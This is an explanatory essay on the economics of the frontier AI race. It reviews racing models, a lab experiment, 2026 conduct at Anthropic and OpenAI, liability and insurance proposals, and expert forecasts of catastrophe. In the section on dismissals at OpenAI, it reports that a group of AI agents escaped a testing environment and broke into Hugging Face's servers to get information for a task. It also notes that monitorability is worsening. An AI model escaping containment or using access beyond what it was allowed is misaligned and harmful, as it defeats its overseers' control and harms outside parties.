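Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions under which players deploy despite a negative expected value. A larger D widens this region because it makes the expected value of more deployments negative without deterring any of them.

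The result depends on the assumptions that somebody will deploy anyway, that the risk is the same whoever does it, and that the player who comes second gets almost nothing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied players who can still decide whether to start racing, and found that mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the AI race has already begun, so each player must expect its rival to keep going.

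That reply is more convincing for a company in a close race than for one with a long lead, since a clear leader delays the first dangerous deployment by waiting. Second place in today's AI market is also worth a lot, as Anthropic and OpenAI each earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Tan's assumption could still become true if the first company to build far more capable AI could shut out everyone else.

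Tan proposes making the leader liable for the harm or requiring it to share the prize. To eliminate the suicide region, liability would have to reach 2D, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which no company could pay. Tan answers that the threat of liability could still deter careless deployment, because smaller accidents and existential ones come from the same failures.

Sharing the prize avoids that problem. In the two-firm example, suppose the winner has to give the loser 40 of its 100. Speed then raises a firm's expected winnings by 6 instead of 30, and both firms choose care whenever their loss exceeds 150, as it does at the original 300.

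Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not stop the race, because the prize would be as large as before. But a small disaster could change how risky the firms think speed is. If it convinced both firms in the example that speed adds 12 points of risk instead of 4, a loss of 250 would be enough to make them careful.

### When self-interest is enough to slow down

Companies can also watch what their rivals do and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety improves at a constant rate g, which is lower than their top speed of 1. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. It permanently ends both firms' profits, which is the only harm they care about. The firms can race at full speed, or "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety does.

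Let α be how quickly a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β how quickly it shrinks with its rival's. The outcome depends on the rate of disaster while racing:

| Rate of disaster while racing | Stable outcomes | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

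The lower limit in this example, a constant disaster rate of 0.5, is a very high risk. At that rate, the firms face a 39% chance of disaster in the time racing takes to multiply their profits by 2.7. Pacing would multiply profits by 1.6 over the same period, with no risk. At any lower rate, both firms would rather race, so neither would gain from an agreement to slow down. Shareholders could accept a risk that everyone else finds intolerable.

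Between the two limits, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race gets about 1.5% less than it would by racing, which is enough to make slowing down alone a mistake. Faster safety research helps by reducing what a firm gives up when it paces. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

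Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that races in private builds a lead before its rival finds out, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. At intermediate risk, firms therefore keep pacing only if the delay before discovery is short enough. Anthropic has had unreleased models well ahead of the ones it was selling, so the delay can be significant. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, as METR did at Anthropic, could shorten it.

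In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, information raises the danger because each team chooses its safety level once and can't react afterwards. The firms in the model discussed here can react, so each has a reason to act safely while the other is watching. The second model is more realistic on this point, because AI companies release models every few months and watch one another closely.

Better information may harm even firms that can react to it. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent and each firm worries that its rival is a reckless type that will never stop. Both firms race until disaster strikes if trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and detecting a rival's stop more quickly can at first make stopping less likely. This is because a firm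 that would see its rival stop almost at once has little to lose by waiting for the rival to stop first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

### Whether more competitors increase the danger

More rivals made the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the same conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) using a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

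When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the two-firm example, this happens when the loss is between 500 and 750. Firms can't protect themselves from the disaster by staying out, so, as Wioletta Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

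That critical number also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In an industry with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because a firm that expects to benefit from AGI spends some of the extra resources on safety. In a crowded industry, it makes AGI less safe. Restricting compute could therefore make AGI less safe if only two or three companies were in the race.

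Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments because, in their model, rivals slow down when one firm convincingly promises to go slowly. In the two-firm example, the rival wouldn't slow down, because going fast is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so a promise would only give the rival an advantage.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three economists, reaches a different conclusion about the number of firms. In its model, players choose how much of a risky activity to do, and disaster strikes all of them if the activity passes an unknown threshold. Adding a second competitor creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable.

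More competitors therefore don't always mean more danger. The case that they do in AI is still fairly good, because companies have to divide scarce chips and researchers between speed and safety. But a merger that removed a cautious company and left the most reckless one in place might not reduce the danger.

### How much of the race comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) distinguishes three reasons for a company to hurry. The company prefers profits sooner (discounting), it bears only part of the risk it creates (the externality), and arriving before its rivals improves its chance of leading the market (the contest).

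The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each of three identical companies chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. A company accepts one more month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least:

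N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

The discount rate r is 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds, and π = 0.5 is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3 companies, the threshold for accepting the delay is about 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. If the companies chose one rule for all of them, they would accept the delay for 0.25%.

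| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but being first brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

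If one company alone cut its research to 0.06%, its two rivals would slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the unlimited common rule. Because the contest and the externality reinforce each other, removing the contest after the externality closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%, but it falls to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%.

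The contest's large role comes partly from the model's inputs. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set κ so that racing companies would spend exactly half their compute on research. The more meaningful finding is that impatience and the externality can't explain why companies that know the risk is 75% would do research so fast. The companies may believe the risk is much lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, those two factors alone would be enough to make them race this hard.

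The benefit of delay is also an assumption. If safety knowledge did not grow during the extra months, a slower transition would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the companies.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to audits but sets no limit on speed, and concludes that it won't slow the race. This follows from the model's set-up, because the Accord changes none of the three reasons to hurry. The Accord could still make the race safer. If audits led every company to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Companies in the model offset part of the gain by raising the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. They take that compute from serving customers, and the model ignores the revenue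 this would lose them, so real companies would probably offset less.

Open publication would have a much bigger effect in this model. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. The model leaves out foreign rivals and people who might misuse published methods, which are two of the main reasons not to publish.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

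A common rule that maximises the companies' value isn't necessarily the best one for society. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long people should use an AI that raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. They should continue as long as:

growth rate > yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life

In Jones's model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction. People at first value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so the risk is as bad for them as losing 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so they should go ahead. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the risk then cancels out the gain.

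The date depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, and if γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the last.

| γ | Years of use before stopping | Income at that point | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
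| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

The top row (γ = 1) shows Jones's best-known result, that people might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Raising γ to 2 cuts the acceptable risk to about one in 23. With γ = 2, consumption can add only a limited amount to wellbeing, so even infinite wealth would justify a one-off risk of no more than one in seven.

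Longer lives could justify more risk than higher incomes could, because years of life gained can offset years lost. A person who cared only about their own expected years of life would accept a risk of death of almost 50% to double the years they had left. That reasoning leaves out the generations who would never be born, and anyone who gives weight to them should accept much less risk.

Jones treats the risk as known, but in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns over time whether a new technology is dangerous. Businesses that have adopted it can't always switch back, so it makes sense to adopt slowly at first and speed up if no disaster occurs. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason for slower adoption, because there is more to lose. Businesses that bear only part of the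 damage adopt too quickly.

This is a good argument for caution about dangers that show up early, but it is less useful for dangers that appear only above some level of capability, because years of safe use of weaker systems would be falsely reassuring.

### Racing in an online experiment

The racing models assume that each competitor works out the best response to the others. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the experiment, and paired them as rival technology companies.

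In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

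A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The table shows the expected earnings in a race of average length and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round onwards.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
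|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's earnings if both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each player's earnings if both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Share of choices that were Unsafe | 64% | 56% | 56% |

In the 60% and 90% groups, two players who always chose Unsafe would have been far worse off than two who always chose Safe. But a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a player who always chose Safe, at a risk of only about 7% or 10% over nine rounds. Players therefore had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally.

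The experiment did not confirm Fernández Domingos and Han's main predictions. They had expected more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no difference. They added the 10% group later. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices in the race either.

The most reliable finding came from an unplanned analysis. The odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just done so. This fits the models in which racing and restraint are both stable and each player's behaviour depends on what they expect the other to do. It doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because both were reacting to everything that had happened earlier in the game.

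The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that falling behind makes people reckless, but it doesn't establish it.

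### Older experiments and what small games leave out

Older research also supports this idea. Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied professional weightlifters, who announce the weight they will attempt and can see their rivals' results. Athletes just behind the leaders took the greatest risks, while those far behind took fewer. These were experts competing for large rewards, so the pattern isn't limited to people playing for £2. If AI companies behave similarly, a company just behind the leader may be more dangerous than one far behind.

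In laboratory tournaments run by Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987), participants at a disadvantage tried harder than theory predicted. In other tournament experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the reward. The results also varied with the rules, gender and whether people had won or lost before.

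Theories of patent races often predict that the firm behind will give up, because catching up costs money and will probably fail. Zizzo (2002) had people play a repeated patent race with uncertain progress, but their investments could not cause a disaster. A firm that is behind can stay in the race for much less money if it can speed up by skipping safety work, so evidence about research spending may not apply to decisions about safety.

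None of these experiments reproduced the feature of AI that worries people most, which is that one developer's risk-taking could harm others. In the 2026 experiment, a setback hurt only the player who won or tied, so a player who chose Unsafe in most rounds but still lost the race escaped the risk altogether. Every player also had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show how much of their risk-taking came from competition.

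The participants knew the exact risk, could not negotiate and would probably never meet their opponent again. Company leaders argue about whether the risk is 1% or 50%, and they have to deal with regulators, employees who might resign, and rivals they have known for years. It is unclear whether these differences make leaders more or less cautious than the participants. Leaders might be more careful with other people's lives than participants were with a £2 prize, or less careful because a trillion-dollar company is at stake.

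A more useful experiment would compare people working alone with people facing one rival or several, and a disaster would cancel a payment to strangers as well as to the players. The experiment could then measure how much more harm to others the players accept when they have a rival.

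## What companies did when speed and safety conflicted

Real companies have far more at stake than people playing for £2, and the public record from 2026 is enough to compare what Anthropic and OpenAI promised with what they did. Both sometimes held back, but only a little compared with the pace of progress. Forecasters estimate that the best-known example, a six-week delay at Anthropic, postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

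These cases can't show how often companies cut corners, because former employees and journalists mostly report disputes, companies publicise their own good deeds, and all of them leave out routine decisions. The cases also can't show how much of the hurry is due to competition, since nobody can observe the same company without rivals. A firm with no competitors might still hurry because it wants revenue sooner or because its leaders think AI will cure diseases.

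### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of capability and the protection each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protection in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

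The third version, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and relies more on published risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

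Futurism suggested a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic was following OpenAI in giving up its founding principles as it grew. The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic could have made the argument about careless rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. After that, the industry failed to reach the consensus on risk that Anthropic had hoped for, and more capable models made it more likely that keeping the promise would hold Anthropic back.

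Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That exception weakens the commitments most when competition is fiercest. Anthropic changed the policy four more times by 8 July, after only three revisions in its first 29 months (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)). Frequent changes may mean the company is learning, but they make it harder for outsiders to hold it to any particular version.

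### The warning threshold for automated research

The policy also contains an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's summary of the July version, overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation must be a plausible cause of the increase.

Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. METR reviewed the evidence and thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic later wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks the company already has.

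Anthropic may have preferred the more convenient answer, but it could also have been honestly unsure, since METR's estimates were both above and below two. METR also used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace. The policy's baseline could put the company further below the threshold.

A wrong answer probably did little harm this time, since METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But the procedure is weak because Anthropic writes the threshold, collects the data, decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and controls how much of the evidence the public sees. It would have the same powers over a much more dangerous model.

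### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, to get information they needed for a task (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators wider access.

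By 1 October OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. The table combines their social media posts with their letter in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | Employee's reply |
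|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was part of the job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | Never shared the company's intellectual property, and removed sensitive details from documents |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | Had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

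OpenAI says all three fired employees broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An internal memo said that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the employees' recommendations. But OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

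Balesni worked partly on monitorability, how well people can tell what a model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Korbak and colleagues say monitorability is getting worse, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving it. Such a commitment could slow a company down if a design with less readable reasoning turned out to be more capable. In September, *The Information* reported concerns about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The three deny leaking that story.

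The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. The reasons given for the firings differ from person to person, which fits both a real investigation that found separate breaches and a search for pretexts. OpenAI's next actions will be better evidence. If METR gets the access that Altman promised, it will be harder to believe that the firings were meant to end that work.

The dismissals could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell how much they may safely say to an outside evaluator.

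### Staff who left and staff who signed

The Hugging Face attack also contributed to researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. He left warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

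Leaving a well-paid job suggests that a person's concern is sincere, but not that the person is right. People who resign are also likely to be more worried than those who stay. In July, a broader group of 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Of those who signed, 394 worked at OpenAI.

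The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways of slowing AI development. They did not ask their employers to slow down alone. Many people inside these companies therefore seem to think that caution works only if rivals are cautious too, as in the economists' models.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic has sometimes accepted a cost for safety. It offers Claude Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, which keeps a powerful hacking tool from most people who might misuse it. The cost was limited because Anthropic could sell the better-protected Fable 5 to everyone else. Restricting access to a finished model also does nothing to slow research on the next one.

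On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

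Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

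Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A sceptic could answer that the delay earned a lot of goodwill with little sacrifice, eleven days after the company's shares began trading and while Congress was considering new laws. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). The price had been volatile, so the rise may have had other causes, but investors clearly didn't panic.

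### How much time the delays buy

Research can continue during a six-week pause in pretraining, because researchers can keep testing ideas with existing models and will have better methods ready when the training run starts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the resulting median delay in dangerous capabilities is two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

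A waiting period directly affects the feedback loop by making researchers use an older model, though one that is only slightly worse. Anthropic's best public scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by about 22 points a year, so a 14-day wait leaves researchers 0.8 points behind and a 60-day wait leaves them 3.6 points behind. If each point adds 9% to research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, researchers lose about 7% of their effort with the 14-day wait and 27% with the 60-day wait. The loss grows if progress speeds up, because the gap between the two models widens.

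In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model separately. The table compares their results with the AI Futures Project's own estimates. It includes the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require and a cap on research compute that Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

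| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
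| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | An intelligence explosion | About a year |

These estimates all rely on one small group's model, and in an earlier version of it the recent speed-up was very unlikely. They are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. Whatever the exact numbers are, a six-week delay to one training run should matter much less than a lasting limit on research.

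In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might buy a year or two. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared that proposal to driving towards the Grand Canyon in fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and he thinks the actual commitment is closer to slowing to 85 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Lifland sees more value in a short wait because it at least gives a company practice. But Lifland's group thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, whereas Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

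### Limits that companies could share

Scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed setting a common limit based on pretraining loss. Companies might agree, for example, not to train a model below a certain loss until they had shown that they could control it. Developers could usually tell in advance whether a planned run would break such a limit, because they can forecast its loss.

A limit on loss would leave companies other ways to make their models more capable. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's researchers warned in their reply to OpenAI that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on loss alone would have completely missed OpenAI's advance from GPT-4o to o3.

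A shared limit would also need a common test that no company could train on and a correction for differences in how companies divide text into tokens. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much development work AI does and how well people can monitor it.

Larsen and Dean would instead limit the compute that companies spend on capabilities research. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one of their examples, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company could earn more in the short run, which might make the limit easier to accept. But somebody would have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research, and a company could try to label capabilities experiments as safety work. Larsen and Dean don't expect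 the year gained to be enough, so they want governments to use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This would target the danger more directly than a cap on compute, but it would require officials to judge whether a model is safe enough. Lifland expects bitter disputes over those judgments because the science of assessing these risks is immature, but still prefers that the government make them rather than the companies.

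### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. xAI published a draft framework but missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. Competition may have contributed to both lapses, but ordinary disorganisation would also explain them.

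Google and Meta also accepted some outside scrutiny in early 2026, when they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part.

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already opposed the idea (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Nvidia would lose business if its customers slowed down. The AI companies gave up little by agreeing, because nobody had yet set a binding limit.

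Chinese developers have disclosed too little about such decisions to make a useful comparison. One visible decision is to publish the weights of the best Chinese models. Doing so gives up control, because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, but it doesn't show that the developer found a danger and ignored it.

### How the market rewards safety

Safety is sometimes in a company's financial interest, because customers avoid products that leak their data or damage their systems, and a court can make the company pay for the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes these "product accidents" from accidents that hurt people who never bought the product. Market forces work better for product accidents because the victims can take their business elsewhere, whereas someone killed by an engineered virus may never have been a customer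 of the company whose AI helped design it.

A good reputation also helps a company recruit. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. This effect is part of what Anthropic calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, mostly welcomes it but notes that candidates may praise the practice because they want to fit in. A larger objection is that Anthropic has the most influence when it is in the lead, and staying in the lead pushes its rivals to go faster.

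Reputation can fail as an incentive for safety when companies share it. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania damaged the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry. Trout expects a comparable AI accident to hurt every developer. Each company would then bear only part of the damage its carelessness caused, and would benefit from other companies' precautions. Companies also have less incentive to do safety research, because rivals can use the results for free.

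### Losses too large for a company to pay

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at its stock-market offering, could cause a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth $100 billion to society (1% of $10 trillion). It is worth only $15 billion to the company's owners, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. If the precaution costs $50 billion, it would be worthwhile for society but not for the shareholders.

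Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it could not pay the damages it would owe. Such a company has less incentive to prevent harm, and overconfidence or the expectation of a government rescue would weaken that incentive further. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but thinks regulation is needed as well.

Insurance can put a price on risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer buys $20 billion of cover at a price based on its risk. If better precautions cut the yearly chance of a full payout from 2% to 1%, the fair premium falls by about $200 million a year. The insurer can also inspect the developer, fund safety research or refuse cover.

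A company insured against losses has less reason to avoid them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Some insurers have enforced useful safety codes, while others have underpriced their policies to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance.

Trout concludes that ordinary insurance alone is unlikely to discipline AI companies enough, partly because policies usually exclude catastrophes. Trout recommends a carefully designed legal requirement for catastrophe cover, ideally from a single insurer owned jointly by the leading developers, so that each has a financial reason to watch the others. The law would also stop a company from meeting the requirement through an insurer it wholly owned. Trout works for an AI insurer, which has an interest in such a requirement but did not fund the research.

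This could help with disasters that cost billions of dollars, and some of the same precautions might prevent worse ones. But no one could pay for the deaths of 10% of humanity, so an insurer would be judgment-proof too. Even at $1 million a life, far below the figures American regulators use, 800 million deaths would come to $800 trillion, more than 500 times the value of the company in the example.

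## What surveys and forecasting panels say about catastrophe by 2100

Advanced AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of 800 million deaths, so researchers can't estimate the risk from past frequency. Instead, they ask AI experts and skilled forecasters for probabilities. Typical answers for this century range from about 0.1% to 25%, depending on who answers and which outcome the question covers. Faster AI progress raises the estimates, but by much less than they differ between groups of forecasters.

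### What the estimate is if progress is slow or rapid

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides the most direct link between capability growth and risk. In its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, forecasters gave the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered once on the assumption that AI progress to 2030 is slow and once on the assumption that it is rapid. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

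| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers if progress is slow, and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, gives examples of rapid progress, such as AI that writes prize-worthy novels, finds new cures for cancer on its own and does years of research in days or weeks.

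The panel began in 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports only small differences between these groups' answers in the first three surveys, so the results probably don't depend much on how many experts came from each group.

The forecasters disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and lead governments to impose safeguards. The panel expects smaller disasters. If an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happens by 2050, the median expert thinks it is as likely to happen by 2035 as later. But if progress is rapid, AI will match the best humans by 2030, so a disaster in 2035 could come too late to affect how developers build those systems. Governments may also act without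 a disaster. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, which leaves about 5% for all other causes. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. On these rough figures, experts don't expect rapid AI progress to make nuclear war or natural pandemics much less likely. But the line between AI and other causes is blurred, because some forecasters thought AI was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe.

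Death counts also exclude the loss of political freedom. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert estimated a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

### How the trend enters an overall estimate

The panel's figures make it possible to calculate how much evidence about AI progress should change an estimate of catastrophe. Suppose only the slow and rapid scenarios are possible, and let w be the probability of the rapid one. Then:

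risk by 2100 = 2% × (1 − w) + 10% × w = 2% + 8% × w

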